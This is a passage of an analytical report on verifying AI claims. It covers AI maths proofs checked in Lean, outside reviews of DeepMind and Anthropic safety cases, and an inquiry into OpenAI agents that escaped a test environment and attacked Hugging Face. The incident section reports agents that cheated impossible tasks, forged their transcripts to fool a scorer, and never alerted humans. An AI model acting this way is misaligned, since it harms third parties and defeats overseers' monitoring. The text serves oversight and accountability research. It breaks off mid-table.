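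Checking that a result is new is harder, because an earlier version may have appeared somewhere obscure. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, and Weil deleted his post. Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at literature search rather than at solving open problems.

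The same mistake is possible even when the model writes a proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Liu reports that one of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. The model may have worked out the proof or reproduced it from its training data, but in either case it had not solved an open problem.

The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI omitted it in August but reported it in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. According to Liu, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, although a family may cover several problems and some of the results may be wrong. About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen.

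Seventeen withdrawals out of 722 is little more than 2%, which is not alarming in itself. But that figure includes only errors found in the first few days, and few people can referee hundreds of papers that quickly. Liu reports that OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. All eleven preprints claimed progress on central problems, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the early count of errors was too low.

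Other disputes concern who made the discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in the New York Times. Both accounts could be true, because "helped to discover" covers anything from the central idea to a literature search. Repeating the laboratory work would show whether the enzyme system exists, but to establish what Claude contributed, outsiders would need dated transcripts of what the group told Claude and what Claude produced afterwards.

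OpenAI's ten results from August raised a similar question. Liu writes that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. OpenAI had supplied a computer-checked proof of every result. These proofs establish that the theorems are true, but not where the ideas came from.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel works properly, a proof that it accepts has no gaps, regardless of its length or author, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it.

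A person still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem the developer claims to have proved. Suppose the theorem is about all positive numbers, but the formal statement covers only numbers that are both greater than 1 and less than 0. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them. Real errors are subtler. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, dividing by zero gives zero, so a statement whose author forgot to exclude zero may be provable for a reason unrelated to the problem. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, devotes part of an appendix to correcting the formal statements of open problems.

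In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. The proof also covered fluids under an external force, whereas the prize problem has no such force. Lean's kernel can't detect either problem because it checks only the formal statement it receives.

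The largest case so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

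menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports four checks, each guarding against a different failure: that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved matched the statement, and that the proof was valid.

- The statement was the easiest part for people to examine, since Mathlib already contained a version of the hypothesis that others had written. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. He could not have made the problem easier by rewording it.
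- A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers used here also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.
- Malicious code in the files could interfere with the checking software. The verifiers therefore also exported the proof in an inert form that could not run anything.

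Outsiders could follow much of the checking. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of the checks, which still listed some as running on 22 November, including a full replay by Lean's standard kernel. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors. The checks also cover a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family called Dirichlet functions, but they don't automatically extend to wider classes.

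By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the prize rules predate AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance may take a while because nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

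The verification is about as strong as public evidence for a theorem can be, but it is much weaker evidence for a claim about Claude. Alpöge has described steering the work towards a promising approach over about six weeks, with Claude well ahead of him by the end. He used an internal version of the model, and menow.fr notes that the published documents contain no protocol that the public could repeat with a subscription. Outsiders can be confident that the hypothesis is true, but they can't tell how many other problems the same model failed to solve, or how far it would have got without a mathematician like Alpöge directing it.

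## Reviewing a written argument that a system is safe

Reviewers themselves have to work through an argument that an AI model is safe, because it depends on test results, judgements about what the tests measure and assumptions about how people will use the model. No program can check such an argument the way Lean's kernel can check every step of a mathematical proof. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments, with access to private evidence. Another team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case with little more than the published paper.

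### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot cover its tracks". Evidence is anything that bears on a claim, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports a broader claim. The parts usually form a tree, with one top claim and the evidence at the ends of the branches, so a critic can point to the exact step that fails.

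In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could do severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As they describe it, the argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, which is some understanding of what it is and of how people run and monitor it.
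2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and a comparison with human employees. It argued that workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It tested the second premise with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

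The logic is valid, but doubts about the premises add up. A reader who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 81% sure that both are true. The conclusion might be true for some other reason, but the argument alone doesn't justify more than 81% confidence in it. In its abstract, DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which would require much greater certainty about both premises.

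### Purpose, claim and setting

Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop for building and challenging safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others.

Reviewers need to know what decision a case is meant to support, because an argument for releasing a model has to meet a higher standard than a research paper that illustrates a method. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell which of these DeepMind's case was. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the summary published with the model. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting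 risk at those levels. Barrett and colleagues listed 14 purposes that DeepMind might have had, from supporting a release to heading off regulation, and then applied the standard for a release decision. Some of what they found missing, such as a log of hazards or a numerical target for risk, would be unusual in a research paper.

The top claim was also unclear. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text was about harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had intended the broader claim, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

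The reviewers then tried to establish which system the case covered. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, but a model in use has a harness, tools and stored memory, which can give it information and access that the case assumed it would have to obtain for itself. The case was for "internal deployment", which might mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

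DeepMind informally limited the safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues wanted measurable conditions for expiry instead, because developers are always trying to improve planning and other useful abilities that would also make a model better at scheming. Their review is dated April 2026, eleven months after the case appeared, so the four months had already passed. An outside review this slow can't inform the decision that the current safety case supports, though it can improve the next one.

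### Routes to harm

Reviewers should make their own list of dangers and compare it with the developer's. Barrett and colleagues considered two routes to severe harm. A model might do the damage itself, or it might weaken the safeguards that would have stopped a later model, either deliberately or because people relied on it too much.

Some of these routes require neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might give the model far more access than its task requires, and an ordinary error could then do serious damage. So the top claim, as worded in the diagram, could be false even if DeepMind's tests measured Gemini's abilities accurately.

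The reviewers also searched history for counter-examples to DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind had labelled its evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two main cases:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. One estimate put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more.
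- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

In neither case did anyone need exceptional skill at hiding. Someone with privileged access made a change, and the ordinary controls didn't stop it.

The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which weakens that example. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose. The CrowdStrike case still contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded. It also makes it less plausible that only an extremely stealthy model could get a damaging change past ordinary checks, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have planned such a change.

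### Defeaters and the weight of the tests

Two team members each checked every step in one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. They recorded their doubts as defeaters. Some defeaters, such as CrowdStrike, rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it is false. Others undercut a claim by showing that the evidence doesn't support it, though the claim may still be true. For instance, if Gemini was sandbagging, its test failures are weak evidence of whether it has the abilities in question.

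The published list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. It had acknowledged, for example, that AI agents act faster than people and that commercial pressure might lead a company to oversee them less closely than it oversees its staff. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts, but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

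Several of the new defeaters challenge the claim that a model would need both situational awareness and stealth. The people who set a task might supply the information that an unaware model lacks, and a model without much stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability could be enough, showing that Gemini lacks at least one of them doesn't help much. Barrett and colleagues recommended that DeepMind change the argument to require showing that the model lacks both.

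The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if a given claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words, on a scale from strong confirmation through neutral to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Confirmation from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
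| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It fails the tests of situational awareness | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

There is moderate evidence for what happened in the tests, but only weak evidence for what the model could do in real use. Most of the evidence on stealth came from two of the five tests, which examined whether the model could cover up what it had done and avoid setting off an automated monitor. A model as stealthy as the best humans should have done much better on these. The tested model's poor results on a third test, a long strategic task, could have come just as easily from poor planning as from a lack of stealth.

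Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the model noticing the same kind of obstacle, so the reviewers counted them all as about three distinct tests. A model could also have noticed the obstacle but failed to act on it, or chosen not to.

Barrett and colleagues did not publish numerical estimates because the tests overlapped and any likelihoods would have been highly subjective. The two team members who did this part of the work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles but that its outputs were not directly useful.

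### The counter-case and the remaining doubt

A list of defeaters doesn't show how they combine, so the reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. This is a weaker claim than saying that Gemini is dangerous. One counter-case combines the objections to relying on the tests. In another, the reviewers argue that the comparison with human employees fails because AI systems can produce more work than people can review and many copies of a model can share the same fault. In the third, they argue that a developer also needs evidence about its own organisation, such as how it controls later updates and who has the authority to stop a deployment. Aviation and nuclear power require this kind of evidence as well as tests of the product.

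Some of the reviewers' demands are impossible to meet at present. They criticised DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, which nobody can prove from a model's behaviour alone. They also noted that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. A developer that relied only on testing would need about three billion independent runs without a failure to support that figure. Barrett and colleagues accept that these gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

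More practically, they want the developer to estimate the risk posed by each doubt that remains after a review, and to justify accepting that risk. They also want the developer to identify the weakest parts of its own case, ideally after the reviewers have independently done the same. The developer could do all of this without any advance in testing.

### What distance from the developer cost

DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers spent part of their time modelling the system, listing routes to harm and assessing how critical the case was, work DeepMind might already have done. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

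The distance also makes their findings harder to interpret. They report that the case lacks a structured hazard analysis, but readers can't tell whether DeepMind never did one or didn't publish it.

The published review does not include any comments that DeepMind made on the draft. The company has revised its policy on the same subject, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind dates that version to 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date. The revision therefore can't be a reply to the published text, though the company may have seen the draft by then.

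### METR's three reviews

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic, and it agreed with the company's main conclusion every time.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk very low |
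| METR's view of that conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR's view of the evidence in the report | Enough to support the conclusion | Several claims weak; METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use | Not enough to support the conclusion |

With each review, METR drew less of its confidence from Anthropic's own evidence. The May review concerned a different danger, so the reviews aren't directly comparable, but this is what one would expect if the models were improving faster than the tests used to rule out dangers.

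METR grades each major claim on three questions: whether the reasoning supports it, whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly and without gaps it could easily have filled, and whether METR believes the claim, based on this or any other evidence. In 2026, the grades for the first two questions were "sufficient", "significant issues" and "critical issues". The October review called the middle grade "non-critical". An issue is significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, and critical if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no "critical issues" grade in any of the three reviews.

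A drawback of this scale is that the grade for reasoning depends partly on whether METR has other grounds for believing the conclusion. In May, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would likely have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic's answers had not been good enough. The same flaw can therefore receive a milder grade because the model has been on sale for months without trouble. Readers can judge the argument better from the grades and METR's descriptions of the issues together than from the grades alone.

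### A claim that METR left uncertain

In its March report, Anthropic made four general claims about Opus 4.6. METR agreed with three: that the model's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of such goals, and that limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. METR marked as "uncertain" the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

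METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that the tests might also have missed something worse. Its examples of clear misbehaviour included cheating on METR's own tasks, with 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by the earlier Opus 4.5. These counts are only roughly comparable because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. METR also expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.

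The overall conclusion still held because the four claims partly back one another up. A model that could hide its goals would still need the ability to act on them. But Anthropic had also relied on the tests in its arguments about three of the eight specific routes to harm. For each of those three, METR found "significant issues" with the reasoning and chose "mostly agree" for the claim, while it fully agreed about the other five. A reviewer has to trace these connections because one doubtful claim can weaken several parts of a case that look separate.

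### A missing answer counted as a no

A survey of 16 Anthropic staff shows how an error can get past a reviewer. Anthropic based its conclusion about automated R&D on their judgments of whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose the lowest option, three said this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

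In March, METR wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, and METR had at first accepted the count.

The error affected the evidence on which Anthropic relied most, and METR treated it as a significant issue in its original review, although 15 negative answers out of 16 would have supported Anthropic's argument almost as well. METR dropped the issue from its updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the text, but METR advises readers to use the original review.

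METR found larger problems in the design of the survey. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether respondents thought the chance was 1% or 40%. Anthropic also asked for clarification only from people whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

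These flaws would be easy to fix. METR suggested surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR also doubted Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated R&D was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR agreed that the model could not do this, but marked as "uncertain" whether that was enough to consider the risk low, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

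METR still agreed that the risk was very low. This was consistent with its objections, which undercut Anthropic's argument but gave no reason to think the conclusion was false. Other evidence could then settle whether the risk was low.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out 90% sure that a model can't automate R&D, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the survey result is 1.5 times as likely for a model that can't as for one that can, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If months of public use without a credible report of automation are ten times as likely for a model that can't, the odds then rise to 135 to 1, or more than 99%. The survey contributes very little to the reader's final confidence.

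A developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether to release a model. METR's outside evidence included its own test results, which are of a kind an evaluator could produce before a release, but the record of public use exists only because Anthropic had already taken the risk of releasing the model. The favourable verdict in May therefore doesn't show that the evidence available at the February release was good enough. The verdict also doesn't carry over to stronger models, and METR stated that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

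### What private answers leave out of sight

A reviewer's private questions can improve a report. During a review published in October 2025, METR asked Anthropic how much direct pressure its training had put on the models' written reasoning, since such pressure could make the reasoning a less reliable sign of what a model was doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had given its first answer privately, so no public reader could have challenged it.

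Private answers can also lead a reviewer to drop objections that the public would still have. In March, METR criticised Anthropic for not analysing why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause in correspondence, and METR marked the issue as resolved. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. METR also marked another issue as resolved when Anthropic said that the model generally reasons openly about its cheating in a certain test. METR published that answer, but readers can't check it.

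Revisions hide other disagreements. An earlier version of METR's October review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3, and readers don't get a list of those removed. METR did better in March, when it published its reviews of both the original and the revised report and listed the issues it had removed: two significant, six minor and one that private correspondence had already resolved. The public report did not yet include the revisions (METR, 2026), so readers with only the second review would have had an assessment of a text they could not see.

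All of this assumes the developer answers honestly. For the October review, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to compare their accounts with those answers. It managed to interview only one, and found no substantial inconsistencies. This is a weak check, and a determined developer could probably deceive reviewers despite it.

When reviewers can't publish an answer, they can still publish the question and say whether the answer made them more or less worried. METR often does this. A later investigator then knows exactly what to ask for, although the public still can't check the answer.

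### Who chooses the questions

A reviewer who starts from the developer's own argument may let it shape the review too much. Anthropic chose which dangers to assess, divided sabotage into eight routes and decided what evidence to offer. The May review covered only one section of Anthropic's February risk report, and METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A developer could get a good verdict by writing carefully about the dangers it handles well and leaving out the others.

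Reviewers can partly correct for this by looking for missing claims. In March, METR pointed out that Anthropic's case depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, an assumption that Anthropic's latest report no longer listed. In the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues did their own analysis of the routes to harm. They recommend that reviewers form their own views before reading the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit what they consider. But reviewers can only add questions that they have the expertise and information to ask.

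An evaluator can also write its own assessment from scratch, as METR did in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report* with four companies. The evaluator then chooses the questions, but it still needs the companies to supply much of the evidence. A developer's own argument is still worth reviewing, because the developer knows the system best and makes the release decision, and outsiders can later hold it to what it wrote.

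Someone other than the developer's management can also call for a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is authorised to request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and urged it to do so next time.

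## Investigating an incident from its records

After an incident, investigators have to establish what the model did, using records that the developer holds and that the model may have been able to change.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, AI agents (models that work on their own with software tools) got out of their isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

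### Matching two sets of evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The two companies found the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff had discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because they had leaked onto the internet and anyone might have picked them up, but the server name was much harder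 to explain that way. The match was strong evidence because each company had collected its material before it knew about the other's.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Later that month, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Fortune (2026) credited with revealing the exact dates of the attack. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's main figures of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day an outside inquiry published its findings.

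### Six days with OpenAI's data

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out that inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which it had added. It could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers.

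| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of 29 July to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full copy of the message board came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | A nearly complete set, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of it |

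By the end they had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Investigators who receive evidence from the company under investigation need a way to tell how much is missing. Wijk and colleagues picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, their sample included 15 messages about the attack, and they found the transcripts for three. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 15 runs from about 4% to 48%, which suggested that they had less than half of the relevant activity. But when OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly, it found matches for six of the 15 messages, a result that would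 not have ruled out their having half or more. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

On the third visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages and believed they had identified who wrote 99 of them. They concluded the agents in their set had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, although the confidence interval for 99 in 100 starts just below 95%. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators thought they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

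How OpenAI selected the transcripts also mattered. It chose the early ones by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily leave out agents that found the board and did something else. The final set included every run of ExploitGym by either model during the incident week that matched a simple search for the board's address. Outsiders can understand a rule like that and work out what it would miss.

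Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all of this in six days. The investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an attacker's dishonest label on malicious code without making clear that the label was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

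A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face turned to GLM, a Chinese model, after the safety guardrails of leading models blocked its analysis. METR's team had the same problem with Sol until OpenAI switched off the relevant filters. Anyone can download some versions of GLM, so investigators could run one on OpenAI's own machines without sending the evidence elsewhere.

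### A record that the agents could change

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had found ways to produce the right answers by cheating. They wrongly assumed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they got those answers, so they developed ways to falsify the transcripts, making them show one command while a different one ran.

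At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified entries. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST, which came from a hidden command. All the cases the investigators found were small tests like this. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed at least one known falsification by the agent that had started the board.

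The investigators couldn't rule out falsification on a larger scale, since a good enough forgery would leave nothing to find. They doubted it mainly because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts and saw none. This is reasonable, but the agents improved quickly, going from adding false text to an output to replacing whole commands in less than two days. A better argument against it is that the agents shared their techniques on the board, where the investigators could read about them, although the investigators didn't search thoroughly for messages that announced a success.

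The usual protection against this problem is an independent log on a machine that the system under study can't reach. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command but a log outside its environment shows a connection to Hugging Face, investigators can trust the log. Records kept by another party serve the same purpose. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. An agent could have changed its own transcript, but to hide the change it would have had to alter Hugging Face's records too.

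Not every outside account is independent in this way. Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,600 actions from the agents' logs, which were in a computing environment the agents had used during the attack. The agents may have been able to alter those logs too, so the logs' agreement with OpenAI's transcripts is weaker evidence than a match with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

Investigators can also check one part of a record against another. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, but agents sometimes saw a clock. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, step 120 probably happened at about 10:10. Wijk and colleagues tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The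 test used stretches where agents saw clocks often, so it overstates the method's accuracy elsewhere. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

A separate question is custody, meaning who held the data, from when, and who could have changed it in the meantime. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the computers that hosted it, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators saw agents try this earlier in the month and fail, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, which was outside the period they were investigating. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board much, since the agents had little reason to.

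A developer could narrow this gap by continuously copying logs to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It could also publish a hash of the logs as soon as an alert goes off, which would expose any later edit, including one by the developer.

The two August reports disagree about how far the falsification reached. OpenAI wrote that no manipulation it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they guessed that a grader would have used similar transcripts. Both could be right if OpenAI keeps a separate log for its monitors, but neither report explains this. Someone with access could settle it by comparing the transcripts from a few of the 96 runs with the logs the monitors received. This matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing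 another incident relies heavily on monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions.

### Where the accounts differ

The most visible disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to their tasks, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They point out that the agents could already produce the right answers, so stealing answers would not have solved the agents' problem.

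The evidence for this is less clear-cut than the conclusion. Sol analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and could tag each with several motives. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both tags. When Sol had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The scorer seems likely to have mattered more, but "to cheat on the test" fairly describes either motive, and Hugging Face could hardly have told them apart without the agents' reasoning.

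The accounts also differ on how many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40%, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators are right, OpenAI counted some answers to impossible tasks as correct, and those answers must have come from cheating. Otherwise, the creators' estimate is too high. The discrepancy matters beyond this incident because ExploitGym scores are evidence of what a model can do.

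Each party disclosed things that the others could not or did not. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did. OpenAI gave the only detailed account of its own response. It reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

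OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody outside the company has examined the decision, because the inquiry's terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The public doesn't know who made the decision, what they knew or whether anyone objected, but legislators who question OpenAI can ask.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's report also omits the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the messages that agents had left for each other in the months before the attack. The outside investigators only summarise the prompt, so readers can't judge how much its wording contributed to the attack.

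No one has independently checked OpenAI's claims about its remedies, either. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the instructions and harness of its commercial products can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. OpenAI calls some of this work preliminary and doesn't report the number of runs. These are new safety claims that need the same scrutiny as any others, but a reader could easily mistake them for findings about the incident.

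### How air accident investigators work

Aviation investigators have decades of experience with companies that hold most of the evidence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the aviation regulator, investigates civil air accidents. Its powers differ from those of METR and Redwood in almost every way.

| | NTSB inquiry | Hugging Face inquiry |
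|---|---|---|
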